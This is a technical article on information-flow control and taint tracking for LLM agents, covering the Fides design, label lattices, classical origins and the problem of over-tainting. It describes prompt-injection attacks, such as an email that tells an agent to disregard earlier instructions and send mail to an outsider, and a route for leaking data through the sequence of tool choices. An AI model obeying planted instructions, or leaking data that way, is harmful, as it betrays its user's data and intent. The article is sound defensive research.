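# Taint tracking and information-flow control for LLM agents, and the problem of over-tainting

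## Agents, untrusted text and security labels

Information-flow control is a family of computer-security techniques that label data, keep the labels attached as a program copies and combines the data, and block an action when the labels on its inputs break a rule. Taint tracking is a simple form of it that marks data from a suspect or secret source as tainted, along with whatever the program derives from that data. Both ideas go back to the shared computers of the late 1960s and 1970s. Researchers now apply them to agents built on large language models, where the main threat is text that an attacker has planted in the data an agent reads. Labels can stop such an attack without anyone having to recognise it. The approach's weakness is over-tainting, or labelling data as influenced by a source that did not influence it, which makes the rules block harmless actions too.

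### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses tool calls based on the results of earlier ones. A tool is an ordinary function that the program can run for the model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information (search the web, read a file), and execution tools, which change something outside the agent (send an email, run a command).

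The loop itself is short. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft that presents an agent design called Fides, break it down roughly like this:

1. The user's message joins a conversation history that opens with the developer's standing instructions.
2. The planner, the part of the agent that keeps this history and decides what to do next, sends the history to the model together with descriptions of the available tools.
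3. The model returns either a reply in plain language or a request to call a particular tool with particular arguments.
4. If the model has requested a call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the history and queries the model again. If the model has replied, the run ends.

The model only produces text that specifies a call. The surrounding program parses that text and then executes the call or refuses to. A check that does not rely on the model's judgement can therefore run before execution.

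Each message in the history has a role: system (the developer), user, assistant (the model) or tool. Before every query, the program turns the whole history into one string, which is the model's input. The role markers give the model a hint about who wrote each message, but they do not physically separate data from commands the way a conventional program separates a file's contents from its own code. A sentence inside a tool result can therefore affect the model just as an instruction from the user would.

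In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. Kim and colleagues call the attack indirect when the instructions sit in an outside resource, such as a web page or document, and direct when the attacker can append them to the user's input. An indirect attacker needs no access to the agent. The incidents they collect include attackers using prompt injection to get into private GitHub repositories and exploiting web-browsing agents to reach users' bank accounts.

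Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains a line telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The attacker needs only the tools for reading and sending mail, which the agent must have to do the user's task.

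### Labels and how they combine

To apply information-flow control to this agent, a developer first has to decide which tools are sources and which are sinks. A source brings in labelled data, and a sink is a tool whose call has an effect that a policy guards. Some tools are both. For example, a web search returns text that anybody may have written, and it may also have effects that outsiders can see, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics.

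A label records how far a piece of data is trusted (its integrity) and, separately, who may read it (its confidentiality). In examples from Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns trusted, confidential data, while a search of the public web returns untrusted, public data. Taint is the restrictive label, for either trust or secrecy, that data carries because of where it came from. The user's message and the developer's instructions normally start out trusted and public.

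Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. This is open to doubt, because Kim and colleagues list attacks that hide instructions in the names and descriptions of third-party tools. The formal model in the Fides paper includes a label for tool descriptions, so a developer could mark a doubtful supplier's text as untrusted, but the paper's own planners give those descriptions the most permissive label.

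For integrity, two values are often enough: T for trusted and U for untrusted. The order between them is written

T ⊑ U

where ⊑ means "is at most as restrictive as". Trusted data may flow into a place meant for untrusted data. The reverse needs special permission.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the join, written ⊔, determines the label of the result. That label must be at least as restrictive as each input label. For integrity, T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, so the result is untrusted if either input is untrusted.

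Confidentiality can have two values as well, public and secret, but sets of people are more useful. Let the label on a document be the set of users who may read it. A smaller set is then the more restrictive label, so the order runs opposite to set inclusion, and the join is the intersection. Costa and colleagues take one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Anything derived from both gets the label

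{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A text that draws on both documents might reveal either of them, so only B and C may read it. A is not allowed to read the second document, and D is not allowed to read the first.

Integrity labels can also be sets, in this case the set of users who could have written the data. Here the join is the union, because anyone who could have shaped an ingredient could have shaped the result:

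{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}.

Both operations are conservative, because combining data can only shrink the set of permitted readers and enlarge the set of possible authors.

Labels with an order and a join of this kind form a lattice. (Strictly, a lattice also has a second operation, the greatest lower bound, which Fides does not need.) The join has to be the *least* upper bound, meaning the least restrictive label that covers both inputs; otherwise a system could satisfy the definition by marking everything secret and untrusted. A full label pairs integrity with confidentiality, and the join works on each half separately, so (T, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (U, {B, C, D}) = (U, {B, C}). Joining the labels of every message in an agent's history gives the context label, which can only become more restrictive as tool results arrive.

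### Two basic policies

Labels have no effect until a rule uses them. Costa and colleagues describe two fundamental rules, which the agent checks just before it runs a tool.

The rule on consequential actions covers tools whose effects matter, such as those that send mail, move money or delete files. Write ℓ_f for the label on the decision to call tool *f*, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ for the labels on its arguments. The call may proceed only if

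ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, ·)

where the dot stands for any confidentiality label. In words: neither the choice of tool nor anything the agent passes to it may derive from untrusted data.

The confidentiality rule covers tools that send information out. If an argument has the reader set S, and R is the set of people who will receive it (the addressees of an email, say, or the members of a group chat), the call may proceed only if

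R ⊆ S.

Every recipient must be among the permitted readers.

In the planted email example, the user's request is trusted, and so is the model's first decision, to read the mailbox. The mailbox tool returns text from outside senders with the label U, and the planner adds it to the history. If the model then requests a message to the attacker's address, that request also carries the label U because it comes from a query that contained untrusted text, and the rule on consequential actions blocks it. The confidentiality rule would also block it if the reader set of the top email in the mailbox excludes the attacker. However, if the policy counts mail to a colleague as consequential, the rule on consequential actions also blocks the summary for the manager.

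The two rules prevent different failures, as Costa and colleagues explain. Under the confidentiality rule alone, an attacker may still use prompt injection to steer the agent, for example into sending a misleading message to people entitled to read its contents, but no data reaches a reader its label doesn't permit. Under the rule on consequential actions alone, data may go to someone outside its reader set, but only when the decision was free of untrusted influence, so one can presume that the user meant it. An agent that enforces both rules can send data only to permitted readers, and only when the decision to send it was free of untrusted influence.

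Most defences against prompt injection involve training the model to resist planted instructions or filtering its input for suspicious text. Costa and colleagues call these defences probabilistic because they may catch an attack but don't guarantee it. Developers often also have the agent ask the user to confirm each risky action, but users tire of these prompts, and attackers can persuade them to agree.

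A label check depends on where a text came from, not on its wording. An email from an outside sender is labeled U whether it contains an attack or a lunch invitation, so rephrasing the attack doesn't help the attacker. This is the method's main attraction, but it also makes the method blunt, since the lunch invitation restricts the agent as much as the attack does. The guarantee also requires that sources be labeled correctly. If an attacker can write to a database that the developer has marked as trusted, the rule on consequential actions will allow calls that the planted text prompted. The confidentiality rule would still keep data from anyone outside its reader set, as long as the reader sets are correct. Labels also don't protect against a model that misunderstands its user, which can happen even when all the data is trusted.

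### Origins in classical computer security

These ideas predate language models. *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes a system that let several users with different clearances work on one IBM computer holding classified files. Its designers observed that people mostly make new files out of existing ones, so ADEPT-50 kept a running record, for each job, of the highest classification of any file the job had opened and the union of all the special categories those files belonged to. The system assigned both to any new file the job created. Weissman named this record the high-water mark, after the bathtub ring that marks the highest level the water has reached.

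According to Weissman, operations staff feared too many over-classified files, security officers feared too many under-classified ones, and his scheme favoured the security officers. He wrote that it "rarely underclassifies" but tends to overclassify files created late in a job, after the mark has had time to rise.

A common illustration extends the rule to relabel every file that a user opens. Someone writing a confidential document looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary, and the dictionary becomes confidential. A colleague working on a secret report then checks a spelling, and the dictionary becomes secret. After someone writing a top-secret briefing consults it, only people with top-secret clearance can use it. In ADEPT-50 itself, existing files kept their classification, but this created a different problem. Denning (1976) pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*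 that, on Weissman's description, a process with top-secret clearance could write whatever it had read into an existing unclassified file. The system kept the record but did not check it before such a write.

Denning's paper supplied the general theory. Her model has a set of security classes, a relation that says which class may flow into which, and an operator, the join, that gives the class of a combined result. If a program computes b from inputs a₁ to aₙ, the join of the inputs' classes must be allowed to flow into the class of b. She showed that the lattice structure follows from little more than consistency. For instance, if a program may copy a into b and b into c, it must also be allowed to copy a directly into c, because it could get around a ban on the direct copy by going through b. The profiles in ADEPT-50 already formed a lattice, the product of an ordered set of secrecy levels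 and a collection of category sets.

The work described so far concerned secrecy. Biba developed a counterpart for trust, now called the Biba integrity model, at MITRE, a research contractor to the US Air Force. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A single security level can't express both requirements, so data needs a separate integrity level.

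One of the report's policies, the low-water mark, inverts Weissman's idea. A program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read, and it may then modify only objects at or below that level. MITRE found that this had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program that read the wrong file could lose access to the objects it needed to do its work, and restarting it was the only way to recover. An agent that can no longer send mail because it has read one outside email has much the same problem.

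The idea later appeared in everyday programming tools such as Perl, a language long used for web scripts. Perl's documentation describes a "taint mode" that marks command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input as tainted, and stops the program with an error if it tries to use them in a command that starts a shell or alters files. For efficiency, Perl generally treats a whole expression as tainted if any value in it is tainted, including the parts that value did not affect. For example, if `$arg` is tainted, so is the whole list `($arg, 23)`, even though the number 23 did not come from outside the program.

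On smartphones, the concern was private data leaking. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) tracked several kinds of sensitive data at once through the whole Android system. It slowed a processor-intensive test by 14% and interactive apps hardly at all, according to the paper's abstract. The 2010 study found that 20 of 30 popular apps potentially misused private information, and the 2014 journal version reports a similar fraction for a second round of apps in 2012.

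Perl and TaintDroid track labels dynamically, while a program runs, whereas static analysis examines the program's text beforehand. Denning proposed building static analysis into compilers. The programmer declares a security class for every variable, and for a statement such as `d := a + b * c`, the compiler joins the classes of a, b and c and checks that the result may flow into d. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, from 1977, presents such a mechanism and describes it as simple enough to fit into most compilers of the time.

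Checking a program before it runs does not slow it down, and it closes a leak that Denning noticed in run-time checks. A program that holds a secret number can attempt that many forbidden operations, and its owner can then learn the number by counting the refusals in the log.

However, static analysis can determine little about an agent's behavior. The loop's code is fixed, but the model chooses the sequence of tool calls and their arguments during the run, partly in response to data not known in advance. Costa and colleagues therefore track labels dynamically on every message, tool argument and tool result. Perl's taint tracking can at least identify which variables enter an expression, whereas each model query in an agent takes the entire conversation history as input.

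## How a model call spreads labels, and what over-tainting is

An ordinary program statement specifies its inputs. When a program executes `y = b + c`, a taint tracker joins the labels of b and c and attaches the result to y. If another variable, d, holds text from a stranger's email, y does not get d's label because the statement does not use d. A program can therefore read a lot of untrusted data while most of its variables stay trusted.

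In an agent, the corresponding step is

y = M(a, b, c, d, …)

where M is the model and the list contains every message in the conversation history. If d is the stranger's email, y has to count as untrusted, even if the email made no difference to it. So does the output of every later call.

### Why one untrusted read marks everything after it

This result follows from four premises, and anyone who wants less restrictive labels has to give up or weaken at least one of them.

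A safe label covers every input that could have influenced the output. If the tracker leaves out an input that did influence it, the policy check can allow an action that an attacker caused. The tracker can't leave out an email just because its text looks harmless, because the system would then again depend on recognising attacks.

A model call also leaves no record of which input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) led to which output tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem. It argues that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the combined labels of all the inputs. Asking the model which messages it used does not solve the problem, because the attacker's text is in the same context and could have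 shaped that answer too.

The agent loop also spreads labels, because the planner sends the whole history at every step. An email that the agent reads at step 3 is still part of the input at step 40, when the agent may be working on something unrelated. The history also includes the model's earlier outputs, with the labels they inherited.

Finally, a join never lowers a label, so once one message is labeled U, the integrity half of the context label stays U for the rest of the run. Even if the user then types "yes, send it", the model's next tool call is untrusted, because the planner adds that trusted message to a history that still contains the email.

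*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, in which every piece of data carries the label "everything" and tracking labels serves no purpose.

Each of the main remedies relaxes one of these assumptions. Hidden variables and separate contexts keep untrusted text out of the history. Influence estimates are meant to reconstruct the missing record. Declassification and endorsement lower a label with explicit permission.

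### The labelled loop in Fides

Costa and colleagues write out the conservative rule as two short algorithms. The planning loop passes messages between the planner, the model and the tools, and a basic planner decides what the loop should do next.

The loop gives the planner the latest labelled message, and the planner returns one of three actions:

- Query the model. The planner supplies the history with its label ℓ_h and the tool descriptions with their label ℓ_T. Whatever the model returns gets the label ℓ_h ⊔ ℓ_T.
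- Call a tool. The loop checks the policy against the labels on the choice of tool and on each argument. If the check fails, the run aborts. Otherwise the loop runs the tool and labels the result.
- Finish. The loop returns the model's reply to the user, with its label.

If the choice of tool has the label ℓ_f and the arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the label on the tool's result is

ℓ_result = ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ ℓ_read

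where ℓ_read is the join of the labels on all stored data that the tool *may* read. The loop attaches the same label to all stored data that the tool may write.

Labeling a tool's output by everything the tool may read also causes over-tainting. For example, a mailbox tool that can open any message passes on the labels of the entire mailbox, unless the developer specifies more narrowly what it reads. Data keeps its taint when written to storage, so a later tool call that reads the data brings the taint back. Developers can reduce this part of the problem by describing tools better, without having to solve how labels spread through the model.

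The basic planner joins the label of each new message into the context label, which every query to the model carries. When the model requests a tool call, the planner gives the choice of tool and every argument the same label as the model's output.

Every argument gets the same label because the model wrote them all in one output. Suppose the user names a recipient and the model copies that name into a message call, along with a paragraph from an outside email. Both the name and the paragraph come out as U. A developer who relaxes the policy, so that the recipient has to be trusted but the text does not, gains nothing with this planner. (The full Fides planner can give arguments different labels, because it hides some values in variables.)

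A model call also merges fine-grained labels on its input. Costa and colleagues let a tool label each field of its result separately, so a mail tool could mark the arrival time as trusted and the body as untrusted. Once both fields are in the history, the next model output carries the join of their labels, which is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues say that this propagation is sound but may be overly conservative. In exchange, they get a rule that requires no judgement about the model.

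### A ledger and a supplier's email

Suppose a user at a small firm asks an agent to send this month's ledger total to the accountant and to read the latest email from a supplier. The ledger is trusted, and the user and the accountant may read it. The email is untrusted, and the user and the supplier may read it. In it, the supplier writes that a delivery will arrive on Thursday. Under the policy, sending email is a consequential action.

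Suppose that the model decides to do all the reading first.

| Step | Label on the source | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| The agent reads the ledger | (T, {user, accountant}) | (T, {user, accountant}) |
| The agent reads the email | (U, {user, supplier}) | (U, {user}) |
| The model asks to send the total | | (U, {user}) |

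The third row follows from the two joins:

T ⊔ U = U

{user, accountant} ∩ {user, supplier} = {user}.

The request to send the total inherits the label (U, {user}) and fails both policies, because its integrity label is U and {accountant} is not a subset of {user}. The loop aborts, although the message would have contained one number from the ledger and nothing from the email.

Now suppose the agent makes the same tool calls and sends the same message, but sends the total before it opens the email. After the agent reads the ledger, the context label is (T, {user, accountant}). The call to send the total is trusted and {accountant} ⊆ {user, accountant}, so both checks pass. When the agent then reads the email, the context label falls to (U, {user}) as before, but only the reply to the user remains, and Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential.

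Opening the email before the ledger would be no better than the order in the table, where the agent reads the ledger first. The model's decision to open the ledger would carry the label U, and since a tool result's label includes the label on the decision to call the tool, the ledger's figures would come back as untrusted. In the table's order, the agent asks for the email after it has seen the ledger, so the email text enters the history as (U, {user}), and the agent may no longer quote the supplier's words back to the supplier. The email gets this restriction because the agent's mailbox search terms could contain something from the ledger, and the results could then reveal it.

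Having the agent do its guarded actions first works when the jobs are independent, as they are here. If the user had asked for the total minus any amount listed as disputed in the supplier's email, the agent would have to read the email before it could send anything.

The labels in the blocked run would have been identical if the email had contained a hidden instruction to report a lower total to the accountant. In that case, the user would have needed the check to block the call, so the block was not a plain mistake.

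### What counts as over-tainting

*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, defines two kinds of error in taint analysis of ordinary programs. Overtainting means that the analysis marks a value as tainted although it does not derive from a taint source. Undertainting means that the analysis misses a flow from a source to a sink. An analysis is precise if it makes neither error.

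With more than two labels it helps to speak of sets of sources. For an output y, let A be the set of sources that the tracker counts as influences on y, and let I be the set of sources that really did influence it. Then

- y is over-tainted if A contains a source that is not in I;
- y is under-tainted if I contains a source that is not in A.

The two errors can occur together if the tracker identifies the wrong source. The tracker gives y the join over A as its label, while the exact label would be the join over I. For the ledger total in the blocked run, A contains the request, the ledger and the email, and I contains only the request and the ledger. The total should have had the label (T, {user, accountant}) but got (U, {user}).

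Over-tainting in this sense often does no harm. If an output draws on one outside email and the tracker also counts another, the output is untrusted either way. Even a wrong label does harm only when a policy rejects it but would have accepted the exact one.

The definition depends on what "influence" means. A workable test is whether the model would have produced the same output without the text. Models can answer differently on repeated runs, so the test has to compare probabilities. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes research along these lines, which it calls a causal-interventional view. Researchers would remove or alter an input and measure how the distribution of the agent's actions changes.

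This test covers only the text that was present, whereas a safe label has to allow for any text an attacker could have put there. The delivery notice did not influence the total, but another email from the same supplier might have. The conservative rule correctly allows for that possibility but over-taints relative to what did happen, and much of the difficulty in the subject comes from this gap.

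People sometimes call it "over-tainting" whenever a label check blocks a harmless action. These blocks can have several causes, which need different fixes.

Label creep, the steady rise of labels during a run, may be accurate. If an agent writes a report that draws on ten documents with ten different reader sets, only two people might be allowed to read the result, and that restriction would be correct. Over-tainting can also happen in a single step, without any creep. In the basic planner the two tend to occur together, because each new message raises the label on outputs that don't depend on it.

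A policy can be too strict even when the labels are right. Suppose the user asks the agent to save the supplier's email in a private folder, and the policy treats every file write as consequential. The text is correctly labeled untrusted, so more precise tracking would not help, and the developer has to change the rule.

The user may also want an action to depend on untrusted data, as in the ordinary request "Pay the amount on the supplier's invoice." The label U is again correct, and this time the danger is real because the supplier can write any number. Someone has to decide to trust that number for that purpose, and this decision is called endorsement.

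Under-tainting has the opposite effect to all of these, letting a harmful action pass. A designer who drops sources from A to reduce over-tainting will under-taint if any of them belonged there.

### Over-tainting in ordinary programs

Program analysis researchers had the same problem long before agents existed, even though they could see every instruction. Yan and Yin surveyed several taint-analysis systems and found that every one either missed real flows or reported false ones, and that many were quite imprecise.

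Schwartz and colleagues use a single taint bit per value, which spreads through an operation as the label U spreads through a join. If a program reads the number 20 as input, doubles it to get x, and adds 5 to x to get y, both x and y are tainted. If the program then tries to jump to the instruction at address y, the analysis stops it, because an attacker who supplied the input would control what the program does next.

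Memory lookups make this harder. Take the three lines

1. `x := get_input()`
2. `y := load(z + x)`
3. `goto y`

where `load` fetches the value stored at a memory address. The input does not become y. It only selects which stored value becomes y. If the analysis looks just at the taint of the stored value, y is clean, and an attacker can pick an x that sends the program to a place of the attacker's choosing. If the analysis also taints whatever a program loads through a tainted address, it catches this attack but raises alarms on legitimate programs. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of tcpdump, a tool that prints network packets. It uses the first byte of a packet to look up the right printing function in a table, so the stricter rule would report an error on every non-trivial run.

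They discuss this as a case of overtainting. Under the definition based on influence, it is closer to an over-strict policy, because the packet does determine which function runs. This is safe only because the programmer chose every function in the table. An agent that picks one of five approved replies after reading an email is a similar case.

Slowinska and Bos argued in 2009 that tainting through addresses, usually called pointer tainting, had serious, built-in problems with both false alarms and missed attacks. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of their arguments apply to using pointer tainting to analyse malware and viruses, not to using it against memory-corruption attacks such as buffer overflows. If that is right, the damage from over-tainting depends heavily on what the labels are for. Following private data through a whole system is much more open-ended than watching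 for one kind of forbidden pointer.

Schwartz and colleagues also describe taint spread. Basic taint analysis only adds taint and never removes it, so more and more values become tainted as a program runs, often with less and less precision. They discuss several ways to remove taint or to track it better:

- Recognise constant results. Programs for x86 processors often compute `a XOR a`, which is zero for any a, as a quick way to clear a register. The default rule taints the zero if a is tainted. Some tools look for this pattern and mark the result as clean.
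- Recognise results that an attacker cannot steer. An attacker can change the output of a cryptographic hash function but cannot feasibly make it produce a chosen value, so some applications may treat the output as untainted.
- Recognise the program's own safety checks. If the code verifies that an index lies inside a table, the analysis may treat the looked-up value as clean.
- Add static analysis, to find out which statements depend on which branches.

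The first method requires an instruction and its operands, and the last two require the code around the value. A model call exposes none of these. It has no statement that combines the ledger with the request and leaves out the email, and no visible branch at which the email stops affecting the output.

An instruction-level tracker could in principle run on the software that executes the model, but that would not help either. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the scores for the next token come from weighted sums over the entire input. A rule that taints a sum when any term is tainted would taint every score. Even after tracking billions of operations correctly, the tracker would produce the same result as the one-line rule in Fides.

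The idea behind the hash-function exception does apply to models, because it limits what an attacker can achieve with an output and doesn't require knowing how the output was computed. The equivalent is to restrict the model's answer to something small, such as yes or no.

### How much of a prompt reaches the output

The conservative rule would cause little over-tainting if models used everything in their input. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from ordinary programs that call a language model. Such programs usually contain a prompt template with placeholders that they fill with data while running, such as "Translate to French: {user_query}". The paper examines what happens to each placeholder's content in the model's output.

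They started from 4,154 Python files on GitHub. They did not have real users' data for these programs, so they had GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model, read each file and generate a plausible value for every placeholder. They then sent the completed prompts to GPT-5.2 and collected its outputs, which gave them 9,083 placeholder-output pairs. GPT-5.2 Thinking sorted the pairs into 24 categories, ranging from word-for-word copying, through paraphrase, summary, and a bare score or yes/no decision, to no trace of the value at all. Two of the researchers classified 200 pairs by hand, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

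The output showed no effect of the placeholder in 13.2% of the pairs, or about 15% when we include cases where the model refused or lacked the information or ability to use the content. At least something came through in the rest. A rule that every input reaches the output is therefore wrong for roughly one placeholder in seven. These cases were concentrated in a minority of files. In a further experiment on 295 files, 244 had only placeholders whose content came through, so a more precise tracker would have found nothing to remove in them.

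Another result from the study sounds far worse for conservative tracking, with only 31.2% of alarms correct. It comes from 62 files that contain a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command or a database query. Three reviewers examined 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, and judged whether an attacker who controlled the placeholder could get content through to the operation. They found that the attacker could do so in 110 pairs. A rule that assumes everything propagates flags all 353, so 243 of its alarms are false.

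The 31.2% figure does not measure how much a model call over-taints, because most of those false alarms do not come from the model call. When the researchers dropped the placeholders that the model had apparently not used, the false alarms fell only from 243 to 204. In 40 of the 62 files, the model's output never reaches the dangerous operation, which ordinary taint tracking could detect from the code.

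The best method in the study combined the filter with a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, which judged from the source code whether the output could reach the dangerous operation. This method cut the false alarms to 2 but missed 14 of the 110 real flows. That may be a good trade-off for a programmer looking for bugs, but the method would let many attacks through if it decided whether an agent may act.

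A placeholder that leaves no visible trace in the output may still have influenced it. Xu and colleagues classified each pair by comparing the placeholder with the output, but the test of influence would require deleting the placeholder and running the prompt again. Among the 41 combinations that the filter removed, they report two in which the model had marked the placeholder as ignored although it had affected the output indirectly. For example, a system prompt subtly changed the style of the generated code. The refusals are also questionable, because a placeholder's content can cause a model to refuse without appearing in the refusal.

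The values were also harmless, unlike those an attacker would choose. In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues reproduced six prompt-injection flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Before the developers fixed the flaws, the model used the injected content to generate actions in all six cases. After the fixes, it ignored the content in five cases and refused in one. Whether a placeholder affects the output can therefore depend on what the attacker writes in it and how the surrounding program presents it, so a lack of effect in earlier runs is not enough reason to label it trusted.

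It is unclear how far the 15% applies to agents. Programmers generally add a placeholder because they want the model to use it, whereas an agent's history fills with search results, old emails and error messages that may have nothing to do with the next tool call. I expect the unused share to be higher for agents, but the study did not measure it.

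## Influence without copying, and what tracking can guarantee

Xu and colleagues looked for traces of a placeholder's content in the model's output. Data can also determine which action an agent takes without leaving any trace in the text.

### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, a program copies or transforms data from a source into an output, as in `x = secret + 1`. In an implicit flow, the data decides what the program does but does not appear in the result:

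```
if secret then x = 1
else x = 0
```

Both assignments write a constant, so a tracker that follows only copied data labels x clean, even though anyone who reads x learns the secret bit.

Even an assignment that a program skips can carry information. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe et al., 2019) gives the example of a program that sets a variable `gotIt` to false, changes it to true if the user's password is "topSecret", and sends `gotIt` over the network. With any other password, the program skips the change, and the receiver can infer from the value false that the password is not "topSecret". This is a hidden implicit flow. When the program executes the assignment, the flow is observable. Hidden flows are hard for a run-time tracker to detect because it monitors only the statements that run.

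In an agent, the model's decisions take the place of the `if`. Costa and colleagues discuss a task in which the agent reads the top three emails and creates a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. Suppose the user specifies that the event should be titled "Meeting" and take place on Friday at 3pm. The calendar entry then contains only the user's words, but whether it exists depends on the emails. If none of them contains a request, the agent stops after reading them, and the missing entry also carries information about the emails.

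### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Noninterference is the standard property that rules out all these flows. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) states it for programs whose variables are either low-security or high-security: the low-security outputs must reveal nothing about the high-security inputs. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ when two stores of data agree on everything public, though their secrets may differ. If P(d) is the store that a deterministic program P leaves behind when it starts from d, noninterference requires that

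d₁ ≈ d₂ implies P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂).

The two-line program fails if x is public, because two stores that differ only in the secret lead to different values of x.

Integrity requires that a change in untrusted data not change a trusted action. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies a version of this requirement to agents. It holds the trusted instruction and the authorised leakage fixed, lets an adversary change an untrusted observation, and checks whether a protected property of the agent's response or action can change.

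Many useful agents violate noninterference by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. The user wants this disclosure, but it violates noninterference because the reply depends on a private calendar.

Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which Schoepe and three co-authors had defined for taint tracking in 2016. It takes one run of the agent, starting from the store d₁, and fixes the sequence of actions in that run. Let g be the function that describes what this sequence does to any store. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d₂,

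d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Under noninterference, the program may take a different path when it starts from d₂, whereas under explicit secrecy the path from d₁ is replayed on d₂. If the secret is true, the two-line program's path is the single step `x = 1`, which has the same effect on every store. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy while revealing the secret.

Read literally, the formula in the Fides paper also allows some copying. The paper's model counts the conversation history as part of the agent's program, not of the store, and g keeps the arguments of each tool call fixed. Suppose an agent reads a salary from a database and posts the figure publicly. Replaying those calls on a database with a different salary posts the original figure again, so the public results match and the run satisfies the formula. The label check is stricter. The figure keeps its confidential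 label as it passes through the model, so the check blocks the post. A definition that matched the tracker would let the arguments vary with the data they came from. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the Fides paper among its unrefereed preprints, so a slip like this would not be surprising.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer "limited information" from the agent's decisions, and they exclude timing and network packet length from their model. The amount of information depends on the number of visible choices. An agent that picks one of 16 public actions reveals up to four bits each time. Five such choices have 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible outcomes, enough to represent any six-digit code. Planted instructions could use this to leak data if the policy checks only what the agent sends and not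 why it acts.

The authors accept the gap because they consider noninterference too restrictive. In their view, it would essentially forbid any call to a tool that may write public data after any call that may read confidential data.

The basic planner comes close to such a ban. It puts the context label on every argument, so after a confidential read it can't send even a constant to someone outside the reader set. Only calls whose arguments the confidentiality rule doesn't check can still leak information. The two properties differ more in the full Fides planner, where a value stored in a variable keeps its own label. A model that has seen a secret could reveal something about it by choosing which of two public documents to send, and a policy that checks only the document's label would allow either.

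### What the classical remedies would demand of an agent

Researchers had looked for ways to enforce noninterference at run time long before there were agents. One is the no-sensitive-upgrade check, which Austin and Flanagan published in 2009. As *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) explains, it allows a program to update a variable only if

ℓ_decision ⊑ ℓ_variable

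where the left side is the label on the information that led to the update, and the right side is the variable's label before it.

For an agent, the variables would include files, calendars and other stored data. Suppose a public note says "free this week", and an agent changes it to "away" if the user's confidential diary mentions an operation. The loop in Fides relabels whatever a tool may write, so the changed note becomes confidential. If the diary mentions no operation, the note stays public, and a later run with a fresh history may publish it. Readers who know the agent's rule can then infer that no operation is planned. The no-sensitive-upgrade check prevents this leak by refusing the change, because the note is public and a confidential diary entry led to the change. The later run therefore reads the same note whether or not the diary mentions an operation.

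Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* that the check stops a program even if the program never uses the variable again. Austin and Flanagan's later permissive-upgrade check allows the write, marks the variable as partially leaked, and stops the program only if it tries to use that variable. In the programs that Staicu and colleagues tested, the original check raised 5.46 times more alarms on average than the permissive-upgrade check, but most of the permissive-upgrade check's alarms were still false.

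A programmer can prevent many of these stops with an upgrade statement, which makes a variable confidential whichever branch the program takes. The programmer can see which variables to upgrade because the code shows what the other branch would have written. But after reading the diary, a model could have made any call its tools allow, so an agent's developer would have to raise the label on every store those tools can write to. This would prevent the leak by over-tainting most of the user's data.

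Secure multi-execution takes a different approach and runs the whole program once for each label. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) defines it as

ME[p](x) = ⋃ { p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ | ℓ ∈ L }

where x↓ℓ is the input with everything removed that label ℓ does not permit, and @ℓ marks the output of that run with ℓ. The public output comes from a run that never received the secret, so it can't depend on the secret, whether through copying, a branch taken or a branch skipped.

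This would work well for the ledger and the supplier's email, at least for integrity. One copy of the agent would see the request and the ledger but no email, and only this copy could take consequential actions. It would send the total to the accountant, and a second copy would see everything and write the reply to the user. Noninterference can therefore allow a public or consequential call after a restricted read, if the call comes from a copy of the agent that has not seen the restricted data.

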